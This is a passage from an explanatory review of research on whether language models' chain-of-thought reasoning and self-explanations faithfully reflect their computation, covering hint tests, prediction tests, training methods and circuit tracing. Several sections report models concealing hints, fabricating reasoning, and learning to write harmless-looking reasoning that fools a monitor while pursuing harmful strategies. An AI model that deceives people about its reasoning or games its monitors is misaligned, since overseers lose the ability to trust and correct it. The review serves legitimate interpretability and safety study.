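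Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, also start from the fact that no text could report everything that happens in the network, but they conclude that leaving something out is ordinary compression. They argue that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. They don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful, only that failing to mention a hint does not prove one unfaithful.

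The distinction is sound in principle. As noted earlier, a bank's letter can omit secondary factors and still be true. But the hint in these cases is rarely secondary, because by the test's design the model answered the same question differently without it. Although every sentence of the Saturn text is true, it leaves readers with the false impression that Saturn's fast rotation settled the answer. The model had the same fact available when it answered "Jupiter" without the hint.

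Other failures are false statements, which cannot be excused as incomplete explanations. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a classification of deceptive outputs, distinguishes fabricated reasoning from omitted steps and one-sided emphasis. In an example of fabrication from Barez and colleagues, researchers added the hint "the answer is 4" to a trigonometry problem. The model wrote several lines of invented arithmetic that ended in 4, and an analysis of its internals indicated that those lines had little effect on the answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites reasoning models that used a hint in a question while writing that they saw none.

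Language models can also give false accounts of their reasoning without a planted hint. *From Hallucination to Scheming* cites work by Iván Arcuschin and colleagues in which models answering ordinary questions leaned towards "yes" or "no" and wrote justifications that contradicted one another. A language model can also misdescribe its own arithmetic when asked about it afterwards.

### Editing the reasoning

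Zaman and Srivastava's defence depends on whether the chain of thought affects the answer. Researchers test this by changing the chain and letting the model continue from the changed version.

For example, a model might be asked for the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. It writes that the third side is 13 cm and adds the sides to get 30 cm. A researcher then replaces the 13 with 16 and has the model finish. If it now answers 33, it used the number in the text. If it still answers 30, it got the 13 from somewhere else. Barez and colleagues describe the second pattern in a case with no edit, where a model miscalculated the third side as 16 and then used 13 in the next step without comment.

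The edits take several forms:

- Cutting the text short and asking for the answer at once shows how much of the reasoning the model needs.
- Inserting a mistake shows whether the model relies on the content of a step.
- Paraphrasing shows whether the exact wording carries information that the meaning does not.
- Replacing the text with dots shows whether the answer depends on having the text at all.

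The early results were mixed. Young reports that Tamera Lanham and colleagues found large differences between tasks in how much Claude models' answers depended on their written reasoning. Their paper, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), also reports that paraphrasing the reasoning gave little sign that hidden messages in the wording were improving the answers. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) reports that models could often reach their final answer from a small part of the reasoning. When the researchers had a model split a question into smaller questions and answer those first, inserted mistakes changed the final answer much more often. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) presents evidence that faithfulness declines over long chains, based on tests that corrupted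 steps at different positions and removed everything after them.

If a model's answer stays the same after a step in its written reasoning is edited, the result is hard to interpret. The model may have ignored the step, or it may have used the step but also had another way to reach the same answer. Barez and colleagues mention an example in which deleting "144 = 12 × 12" did not change the square root the model gave, and networks often have redundant ways to compute a result. An edit can also produce text unlike anything the model would write, and the model's response to such text may reveal little about its normal behaviour.

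If editing a model's chain of thought changes its answer, that shows the text mattered, but not necessarily its meaning. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, improved results on some problems, apparently by giving the model more steps of computation. Deleting a chain of thought also removes this extra computation, which could itself change the answer.

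Zaman and Srivastava applied two such tests to cases that had failed the hint test. They used three small models and three hints: a professor's opinion, metadata containing the answer, and black squares marking an option. At least 80% of the answers changed by a hint came with no acknowledgement of it. They then replaced those chains of thought with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases for many of the combinations they tried, and in 60% for one model with the black squares. With two larger models, the share reached 72%, again with the black squares, but was close to zero for most of the metadata cases.

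Their second test changes the model instead of the text. It adjusts the model's weights to make it "unlearn" one reasoning step, then checks whether its answer changes when it writes no reasoning. For the smallest Llama model, at least half of the testable chains of thought passed. But the standard is low, because a chain passes if unlearning any one step changes the answer, so a ten-step argument with nine irrelevant steps would count as faithful.

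The researchers' automatic judge was also weak. It agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, which is easy when acknowledgements are rare, but only 36% of the acknowledgements it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. The researchers repeated both tests on chains of thought that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions held.

### How a hint reaches the answer

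To separate the effect of the hint from the effect of the text, Zaman and Srivastava mixed and matched the two. Let *x* be the question without the hint and *xₕ* the question with it. Let *c* and *cₕ* be the chains of thought that the model wrote in each case, and let *p* be the probability it gives to the hinted option. Then

direct effect = *p*(*xₕ*, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *cₕ*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

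In the planet example, suppose the model gives Saturn a probability of 0.05 given the plain question and its original reasoning. Adding the professor but keeping the original reasoning raises this to 0.25, a direct effect of 0.20. Leaving the professor out and pasting in the reasoning about Saturn's poles raises it from 0.05 to 0.65, an indirect effect of 0.60. Most of the professor's influence would then have passed through the reasoning, even though it never mentions him.

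With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on every dataset, though it was sometimes larger than the direct effect and sometimes smaller. Metadata acted mostly directly, as one would expect of a hint that gives the answer, while black squares acted mostly through the text.

This is good evidence that many of these chains of thought help produce the answers. A reader who found a mistake in the argument about Saturn would have found part of what caused the wrong answer. But the reader still wouldn't know that the professor's opinion had prompted the argument, or that a different opinion might have prompted a different one. Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought "causal" if changing it would change the answer, and accept that it then offers partial transparency, but they reserve the word "faithful" for one that also discloses the other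 relevant causes. The two papers disagree mainly about how much a reader may conclude from the text, and less about what happens in the model.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful if the prompt influences the answer through the chain of thought, and unfaithful if the influence bypasses it. One proposed measure compares how sensitive the answer is to the words of the prompt and to the words of the reasoning, so researchers don't have to design a hint for each task. Under this definition, the argument about Saturn could count as largely faithful without mentioning the professor.

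Zaman and Srivastava's other argument is that models mention the hint if they get more attempts. For each question they generated 128 responses and kept the *n* whose answer changed to the hinted option. If *c* of these acknowledge the hint, the chance of finding at least one acknowledgement among *k* of them is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With the professor hint, Google's gemma-3-4b reached almost 90% at *k* = 16, while the two Llama models stayed below 50%. With metadata and black squares, extra attempts made little difference for any of the small models.

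They take the rising curve as a sign of incompleteness, but the formula can only rise or stay level as *k* grows. If 16 of 128 chains of thought acknowledge the hint, the chance of seeing at least one acknowledgement is 12.5% for one attempt and about 90% for 16. A model that mentions the professor at random one time in eight would therefore produce the same result as gemma. The flat curves don't rule this out, since an acknowledgement rate close to zero stays close to zero over 16 attempts. A user normally sees one chain of thought, which in this example would leave out the hint seven times out of eight.

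### Signs of unfaithfulness beyond the text

These results matter to developers because they read chains of thought, often with automatic monitors, to catch misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that thinking out loud moves more of the relevant computation into language, where monitors can read it. But Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which models rewarded for reasoning that satisfied a monitor learned to write harmless-looking text while still carrying out harmful strategies. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, released in September, is harder to monitor through its chain of thought than its predecessor was.

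Several groups have therefore looked for evidence beyond the text itself. For every step, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, compare the earlier steps it logically needs with the earlier steps that change the model's prediction of it. In the triangle problem, the perimeter needs the length of the third side. If an unrelated remark earlier in the text also changes the model's prediction of the perimeter, the perimeter has a hidden dependence on that remark. Their unfaithfulness score is the share of all dependence on earlier steps that the logic does not account for. The score rose with the model's uncertainty but had no consistent relation to whether the answer was right, so a correct answer is poor evidence of a faithful chain. Because the calculation takes the question as given, it would not by itself reveal an answer copied straight from a hint in the question.

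Traces of a hint can also appear inside the model. Zaman and Srivastava examined chains of thought that never used words related to the hint, such as "Stanford" or "professor". They translated the model's internal values at each point into the words those values most closely matched. Hint-related words appeared near where the model stated its answer, near "however", and at the start of numbered steps. This suggests that the hint was active while the model wrote the reasoning, but does not show that it affected the next word.

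Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, used a similar translation to detect unfaithful chains of thought. They compared pairs of chains of thought for the same question, one labelled faithful and the other unfaithful, and found the words whose internal traces differed most between the two. In the unfaithful ones, traces of words about the problem's context faded early, and traces of words for explaining and reporting became dominant. A simple classifier then scored new chains of thought by how strong these traces were and how they moved through the network.

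Averaged over five datasets with a Qwen model, the detector, which uses the model's internals, had a balanced accuracy of 74.9%, where guessing scores 50%. A language model reading the text scored 57.5%, and a test based on cutting the reasoning short scored 60.7%. The internals evidently contain useful information that a reader of the text misses, but the detector still makes too many mistakes to determine whether a single explanation is faithful.

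Another problem is that the detector may partly have learned to reproduce experts' opinions, because four of the five datasets come from a benchmark that *From Hallucination to Scheming* describes as annotated by experts. When Levy and colleagues asked educated readers which sentence had influenced a later one, the readers did barely better than chance. Experts with more time may do better, but with a planted hint, researchers know at least one cause of the answer without relying on anyone's reading of the text.

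## Self-explanations judged by whether they help predict the model

The hint test only produces evidence when the hint changes the model's answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, expect the test to stop working on the strongest models, which increasingly ignore hints. But hints still changed about a third of the answers in Young's tests of open-weight models. The hint test also doesn't show whether a self-explanation is useful when there is no hint.

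Mayne and colleagues propose a different test of faithfulness, based on whether reading the explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions more accurately. If a model diagnoses a patient with heart disease and the explanation is his age, someone who reads this should be better at guessing the model's answer for a similar but younger patient.

### The prediction test

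The test uses a second language model, the predictor, as the observer:

1. Ask the model under study a question with two possible answers, and record its answer and its explanation.
2. Pick a related question.
3. Show the predictor the original question, the answer and the related question, and have it guess how the model will answer the related one.
4. Have the predictor guess again, this time with the explanation.
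5. Put the related question to the model and mark both guesses.

The score, called normalised simulatability gain, is

gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30. Over 1,000 related questions, the predictor makes 210 mistakes instead of 300, or 30% fewer. This is a net figure, so the explanations might have corrected 150 wrong guesses and spoiled 60 right ones. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means accuracy didn't change, and a negative gain means the explanations lowered it.

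The results of these tests depend heavily on how researchers choose the related questions. Mayne and colleagues took records from six public datasets, one of them synthetic, on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. Each related question was another record from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. They avoided invented changes because these can produce impossible cases. One earlier method, for example, produced a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through the menopause at 40 or later. A seventh set consisted of computer-generated dilemmas about self-driving cars. They took 1,000 pairs from each set and used the 7,000 pairs to test 18 models with five predictors.

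### Gains and failures

Explanations raised the predictors' average accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalised gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. The table shows ten of the models, and its last column gives the share of cases in which all five predictors guessed wrongly after reading the explanation.

| Model | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Normalised gain | All five predictors wrong |
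|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
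| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The gain from explanations rose with each increase in model size in the Qwen family, but the highest gain, 36.5%, came from Gemma 3 4B, a small model. That model was right only 52.6% of the time on the six datasets with known answers, so explanations can help predict a model's answers even when the model is often wrong. Letting a model reason for longer made little difference. For the Qwen models, the short explanations written for users, which averaged about 135 words, helped predictors more than the full chains of thought, which averaged 722.

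Some of the remaining mistakes were unavoidable, because models do not always give the same answer twice. Mayne and colleagues calculated that someone who knew each model's most likely answer to every question would have scored 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. Both ceilings are far above the actual gains of about 35%.

The gain also varied widely between subjects. It was 42.8% on diabetes and 6.0% on the driving dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%. On average, that model's explanations of its moral choices made predictions of its behavior less accurate.

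Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors wrongly predict the model's answer to a related question after reading it. The definition does not require the predictors to have been right beforehand, so explanations did not cause all of these errors, but they clearly caused some. In one dilemma, a car with failed brakes can continue ahead into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and wrote that keeping to the current path is generally preferable to swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices and justified the first by "the principle of not taking active measures".

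The stated principle cannot be the whole reason for the first choice, because it applied equally to the second. Both models let the men die both times, which suggests that gender mattered but doesn't prove it, because each model answered each question only once. In another dilemma with equal numbers of deaths, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was choosing arbitrarily. If it was breaking ties at random, repeated runs would have shown this.

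In a second example with a similar gap, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white manager who had never married earned more than $50,000, and named her occupation as the dominant factor. It predicted that a black, divorced woman with the same job and education did not. The explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status, and because both had changed, we can't tell which one reversed the answer. Across the whole income dataset, highly misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble putting the relevant considerations into words, and that concealed social bias explains little of the failure. That is a reasonable conclusion about the average case, but it doesn't rule out concealed bias in a particular one.

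### Predicting the answer without giving its cause

An explanation can pass the prediction test without describing what caused the answer. Suppose the invented bank with the district rule tells northern applicants that their income was too low. In its records, low income and a northern address always go together, so an observer who believes the explanation will often predict correctly that the bank approves someone with a higher income. The false explanation helps as much as the true one would, and the records contain no well-paid northern applicant whose rejection would show that it is false.

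Few datasets have factors that match this closely, so some pairs of records would usually distinguish the two explanations. Still, while the preference for realistic records means predictors don't have to consider impossible patients, it also makes it harder to detect when an explanation cites a stand-in for the real factor.

A true explanation can also fail to improve predictions if the predictor already guesses correctly, either because the related question is easy or because the predictor tends to answer as the model does. A low score is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is false.

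Researchers who define explanation by its link to the model's inner workings reject the prediction test. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that the "explanations" language models produce are not really explanations, because they do not accurately reflect the mechanical process behind the output. He thinks they can still be valuable for prompting critical thought. The prediction test can't refute him because it doesn't examine that process. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, avoid the dispute by defining an explanation as a claim about behaviour that experiments can check, not an account of internal computation.

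If faithfulness is defined narrowly, as helping people predict a model's behaviour, then this test measures something people need. A hospital, for example, may want to know how a model will handle the next patient. But a woman refused a loan wants to know which facts counted against her, and explanations that predict the model's decisions on other applicants well may still be wrong about her.

### Whether models know themselves better than outsiders do

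Mayne and colleagues considered the possibility that any sensible explanation would have helped. Without explanations, their predictors too often expected the model to change its answer. They made this mistake in 17% to 39% of the cases where the model kept its answer, depending on the predictor. Explanations lowered the rate to between 12% and 20%. A confident defence of the original answer might reduce these errors regardless of who wrote it.

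They tested this by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations produced larger gains than the replacements in all five families, even where the outside models were stronger. The difference ranged from 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 to 4.3 for GPT-5.

One pair of explanations shows how this can happen. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed that she had been there for less than three years, while Sonnet 4.5's stressed her low salary in a junior post, given her age and degree. In the related record, she had a postgraduate degree and had been at the company for three to five years. GPT-5.2 then predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet 4.5 still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted both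 models' answers when they read each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when the researchers swapped the explanations.

Mayne and colleagues see the advantage of self-explanations as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about a model that only the model itself has. The advantage is real, but small compared with the gain from other families' explanations. GPT-5 models' own explanations gave a gain of 35.9%, and other families' explanations gave 31.7%, or 88% as much. Across the five families, this share ranged from 88% to 95%. Most of what the predictors learned was apparently not specific to the model they were predicting.

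There are several ways to account for the rest:

- Reasoning models may draw on the reasoning they have just written, which outsiders cannot see. This can't be the full story, because the Gemma 3 models write no such reasoning and still had an advantage, although it shrank to 0.8 points when the researchers included all four sizes.
- The researchers varied at random whether a model gave its explanation before or after its answer. An explanation that comes first can shape the answer, and a model needs no insight into itself to be consistent with what it has already written.
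- A model's explanations and its later answers may both come from the same opinions. Two managers who disagree about why staff resign would each explain their own forecasts better than the other's, simply by giving their views on staff.

The last reading is the simplest, and the experiment can't rule it out. Self-explanations would still be useful if it were true. The outside models were explaining their own answers and weren't shown how the other model had answered similar questions. Someone who had studied a few hundred of GPT-5.2's answers might explain it better than it explains itself. Mayne and colleagues therefore go beyond what they tested when they write that self-explanations hold information "not derivable from a model's input-output behavior".

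### Beyond yes-or-no questions about records

The main results come from short descriptions with a few labelled features, where a useful explanation only has to identify the two or three that matter. When Mayne and colleagues tested written questions about social stereotypes, the gain was 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for each on the main datasets. On the main datasets, the gain also shrank as the related records became less similar to the original record.

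Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, took general-knowledge questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and made related ones by, for example, replacing a key term, changing "all" to "some", or adding a relevant fact. Explanations raised a weaker AI judge's accuracy at predicting the model's answers by about 30 percentage points on average, and a stronger judge's by about 15. They helped about equally whether the model had reasoned step by step before answering or justified its answer afterwards. But the gain depended heavily on how the researchers had rewritten the questions. Without explanations, the weaker judge scored only 40.5% on questions with added facts, which is below chance. Judges could apparently decline to guess, so part of their improvement may have come from declining less often.

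Hong and Roth also tested people, who saw a "robot" answer a question and then predicted its answer to a follow-up. They too predicted better with explanations, which matters because Mayne and colleagues used only AI predictors. Those predictors also weren't the strongest available. Explanations raised accuracy from 79.4% to 84.2% with Gemini 3 Flash as the predictor and from 65.0% to 76.9% with Qwen 3 32B, which are normalised gains of about 23% and 34%. Someone who already knows a model well will probably learn less from its explanations.

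Most requests to language models have no fixed set of answers to predict, so Karvonen and colleagues instead predict whether a particular behaviour will become more or less common. An AI investigator looks through a model's responses, mostly to real users' requests, and picks out an odd behaviour. It then edits the prompt in different ways and collects 30 new responses to each version to see whether the behaviour persists.

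In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining code that contained a random-number function. In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the function's range as 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. The function's two inputs were misleadingly named "max" and "min". When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. In this version of the test, a predictor reads the original exchange and a proposed edit, then estimates the chance that the edit would change the behaviour.

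Karvonen and colleagues used the test on three tools that turn a model's internal values into words or labelled features. All three had previously helped AI auditors find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, but in this test none of them helped Claude Opus 4.8 predict better than it could from the exchange alone. When an edit did change the behaviour, only 0.6% of one tool's outputs described the edited feature as the cause. The predictor usually found both the feature and the behaviour in the output, but had to guess whether one led to the other. The tools' success with planted behaviours was therefore a poor guide to how well they would work on natural ones, and the same may be true of self-explanations that do well on planted hints.

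### Training models to explain themselves

If researchers can score explanations automatically, they can also train models to raise the score. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) did this with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B. They compared the model's answers to a question with and without an added random word, such as an adverb, or an added opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A".

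Let *I* be 1 if the addition changed the answer and 0 if it did not, and let *M* be 1 if the explanation mentions the addition and 0 if it does not. The reward was

*r* = 1 if *M* = *I*, otherwise 0

The model therefore earned nothing for leaving out an addition that had changed its answer, or for mentioning one that had not. Half the training examples were of each kind, so always mentioning the addition, or never doing so, would earn only half the available reward. The final test was the correlation between *I* and *M* over a whole dataset, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. The models trained on two datasets, and the researchers tested them on new questions from the same two and on two others:

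| Model and addition | Same datasets, before | Same datasets, after | Other datasets, before | Other datasets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random word | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Qwen, random word | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Llama, opinion | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Qwen, opinion | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

The training worked in all four cases on familiar datasets. On unfamiliar ones, it worked very well for Qwen with opinions and partly for Llama, but the results for random words stayed close to zero. The opinions always came from the same short list of phrases, so Qwen's score of 0.69 shows that it could handle new questions but not that it could handle new kinds of influence. Training on one kind of addition barely helped with the other. The most promising result was a correlation of 0.18 for Llama, but the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which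 kind Llama had trained on.

The scores may also make the explanations look better than they are. Cheah and colleagues decided which additions were influential before training began, and they acknowledge that the trained models' decisions may have shifted towards those labels. They detected mentions of the additions by matching words, which can reward a very poor explanation. In one example, the question was what Remy, who is in a hurry, will want to do after giving directions quickly. When the researchers inserted the word "tutorially" into one option, Llama switched to the other, that Remy needed to make sure the directions were accurate. The trained model explained that Remy would want to carry on "without worrying about making sure they are accurate or organized in a tutorially fashion". This explanation earned the full reward because it contains the inserted word, but it contradicts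 the model's answer and gives no indication that the word changed the answer.

Cheah and colleagues also trained models to say yes or no when asked whether an addition had changed their answer. The models became much better at this on familiar data, but when asked for an explanation, they still failed to mention the additions that had influenced them.

Karvonen and colleagues found a similar gap with more varied material. They measured the effects of thousands of prompt edits, then used these to train models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved substantially on new cases, on prompts from a different source, and on planted hints, which were not part of the training. This is better evidence of general learning than Cheah and colleagues' results, but the skill has little use by itself, because anyone who can name the edit can usually try it. An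 explanation is more valuable when it reveals a cause that nobody had thought of, and training models to write such explanations gave weaker and mixed results.

A method can look far better than it is when it is tested on planted hints. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) describes a method in which a second model predicts answers from a model's explanations. Karvonen and colleagues report that Hase and Potts got an improvement of 35 percentage points with hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

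*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) also trains a model to make its explanations and behaviour agree, by changing either one to fit the other. The researchers first taught a model to imitate 100 biased coins. It learned to produce about the right share of heads for each coin, but often could not state the bias of coins for which it had seen only the results of tosses. Training it to make its statements match its own tosses raised the *R*² between the two from 0.24 to 0.64 on ten coins left out of that training, where 1 would be a perfect match. A model trained directly on the true biases of the other coins did about as well on those ten, with 0.62.

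Pres and colleagues then asked Llama 3.1 8B to state rules for when it would refuse a request. At first, its rules included refusing requests involving discrimination, but it then wrote an argument for ignoring non-Western thinkers. After they trained its explanations to match its behaviour, another model given its rules could predict Llama's refusals on new requests with 92% accuracy, up from 36%. When they instead trained its behaviour to match its rules, its failure rate on a standard test of harmful requests fell from 15.0% to 0.5%, and it refused few additional harmless requests.

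Either change makes the model more predictable, so either could improve its score on a prediction test. Changing the behaviour may be the better choice for a developer who wants a model to keep to its stated rules. But it doesn't help someone who wants to know why the model gave an answer last week, because it doesn't make the explanation that came with that answer any more accurate.

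## How a language model adds two numbers, according to itself and to its internals

To check whether a model's explanation of its own answer is true, a researcher has to compare it with the computation that produced the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for a simple sum in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024. When they asked the model for 36 + 59 in one word, it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got this, it wrote that it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but when the researchers traced the computation, they found that the model had used a different one.

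The model had worked along parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum. Components that respond to numbers near 36 and near 60 activated a component for sums near 92. Another path dealt only with last digits. Components for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a component for that pair, which activated one for sums ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the two results together give the answer.

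The model's account is partly right, because the model did use the memorised fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. But Lindsey and colleagues found no step that carried a 1, and a model that has already estimated the sum doesn't need one. They attribute the mismatch to training, an explanation that doesn't require the model to have hidden anything. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add through millions of small adjustments to its weights, and nothing forced its explanations to match its method.

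A prediction test like Mayne and colleagues' would probably miss this error. Whenever the model adds correctly, the school method gives the same answer, so an observer who believed the explanation would still predict the model's answer.

The internal account also covers cases that one wouldn't expect from the model's own explanation. The component for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active when the model completes a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this component with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model wrote 1998 instead.

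### How the researchers obtained the internal account

The method comes from a companion paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), *Circuit Tracing*. The individual units inside a language model, called neurons, usually respond to many unrelated things, so a list of active neurons explains very little. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for the layers that process information at each word. They built it from "features", units that are rarely active and often correspond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 6. Training minimises

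Σ ‖*ŷ* − *y*‖² + *λ* × sparsity penalty

where *y* is the output of an original layer, *ŷ* is the substitute's imitation of it, and the penalty grows with the number and strength of the active features. The constant *λ* sets how much accuracy the researchers will give up to have fewer features to read.

The largest substitute for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each word or piece of a word, and it imitated the original layers with an error of 21.7%. The researchers also built a substitute for a smaller 18-layer model, with an error of 11.5%. When they ran it in place of that model's layers, it chose the same next word as the original on 50% of test prompts. They left out words that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher.

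To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add a correction wherever the substitute model differs from the original. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words. The patched substitute then reproduces the original's output exactly, but only because of the corrections, which nobody can interpret. They point out that it may still use different mechanisms from the original.

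They next draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. With the attention patterns fixed, the influence of one feature on another is

influence = activity of the sending feature × weight of the connection

and a feature's total input is the sum of the influences on it. Fixing attention makes the graph simple to calculate, but leaves out why the model moved information from one place to another. In one example, the researchers asked Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865. The graph traced its answer, "B", to a feature for text following "(b)". It did not show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year.

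Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so a program prunes those that matter least to the output. The default settings typically remove nine out of ten nodes (features, words and corrections) and reduce the behaviour explained by about 20%. The figures for one prompt show the cost of pruning further:

| Nodes left in the graph | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
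| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for. The smallest graph has about a ninth as many nodes as the largest and accounts for two-thirds as much of that input.

People then sort the remaining features into groups and name them. Ameisen and colleagues at first mistook the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 for one that represents sums ending in 5, because they judged it by the texts in which it was active. For addition, they could check a label by plotting the feature's activity over all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Few other subjects can be checked so completely, so wrong labels are probably more common elsewhere. The description of one path for size and one for the last digit is also simplified, since the researchers' diagram has a third path of intermediate precision.

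### Testing the account on the original model

The account so far describes the substitute. To test whether the original works the same way, the researchers intervene in it, usually by reversing the activity of a whole group of features. When they reversed the features for the final 6 in 36, the last-digit path weakened, the rough-size path stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. Suppressing the features for the approximate size of either number weakened the rough-size path but did not affect the last-digit path.

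Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits. The earlier answer looks as if the model had replaced 6 + 9 with 9 + 9, but when the researchers suppressed the final 9 instead, the model answered 91, while 6 + 6 would have given 92.

The answer 98 doesn't refute the model's own account either, because a person who carried the 1 would also get 98 from 39 + 59. The independence of the two paths is better evidence against it. In the school method, the tens depend on the carry from the ones, so disrupting the ones should also disturb the tens. The corrections allow for another process that nobody has identified, but the two paths clearly affect the answer, and the model's account includes only part of one.

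There is also a mathematical reason to expect a step like the feature for a 6 and a 9. A feature adds up separate contributions from the two numbers and becomes active if the total is high enough. If *f*(*a*, *b*) is the total for *a* + *b*, then

*f*(1, 4) + *f*(2, 3) = *f*(1, 3) + *f*(2, 4)

Suppose the feature is active when its total is above zero, and is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The totals for those two pairs are then positive, and they add up to the same amount as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. At least one of these other totals must therefore be positive too, so the feature will wrongly respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. This means no single feature can detect a sum of 5 directly from the two numbers. The original neurons have the same limitation, so the model needs an intermediate step, which memorised pairs of digits can provide.

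The interventions are a coarse test. Lindsey and colleagues generally changed many features at once, and they tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. However, they chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, which makes agreement more convincing. In a broader test, the graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. A change made to both the substitute model and the original had fairly similar effects one layer later, but the differences grew with each further layer, so a single link in a graph is more trustworthy than a long chain.

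The method gave Lindsey and colleagues "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say that even these capture only a small part of what the model does. The case of 36 + 59 shows that a model can misdescribe its own arithmetic, but selected successes are no basis for estimating how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues also conclude that only "an overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe the model's mechanisms faithfully, and nobody could read such a graph as an explanation.

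### When an algorithm describes a network exactly

Causal abstraction is a theory of how a simple explanation could avoid this trade-off. It allows an explanation to ignore almost everything in a network and still be exactly true of the rest. If that is possible, Rudin was wrong that a perfectly faithful explanation would have to be the model itself.

The theory treats both the network and the proposed algorithm as systems in which people can intervene. Let *N* be the network and *A* the algorithm. A map *τ* translates the network's internal states into values of the algorithm's variables, and *ω* translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every input *b* and every permitted intervention *i*,

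*τ*(*N* run on *b* with *i*) = *A* run on *b* with *ω*(*i*)

Changing the network and then translating its state into the algorithm's terms must give the same result as translating the change and then running the algorithm with it. This requirement is much stricter than fidelity, which only compares outputs on unaltered inputs.

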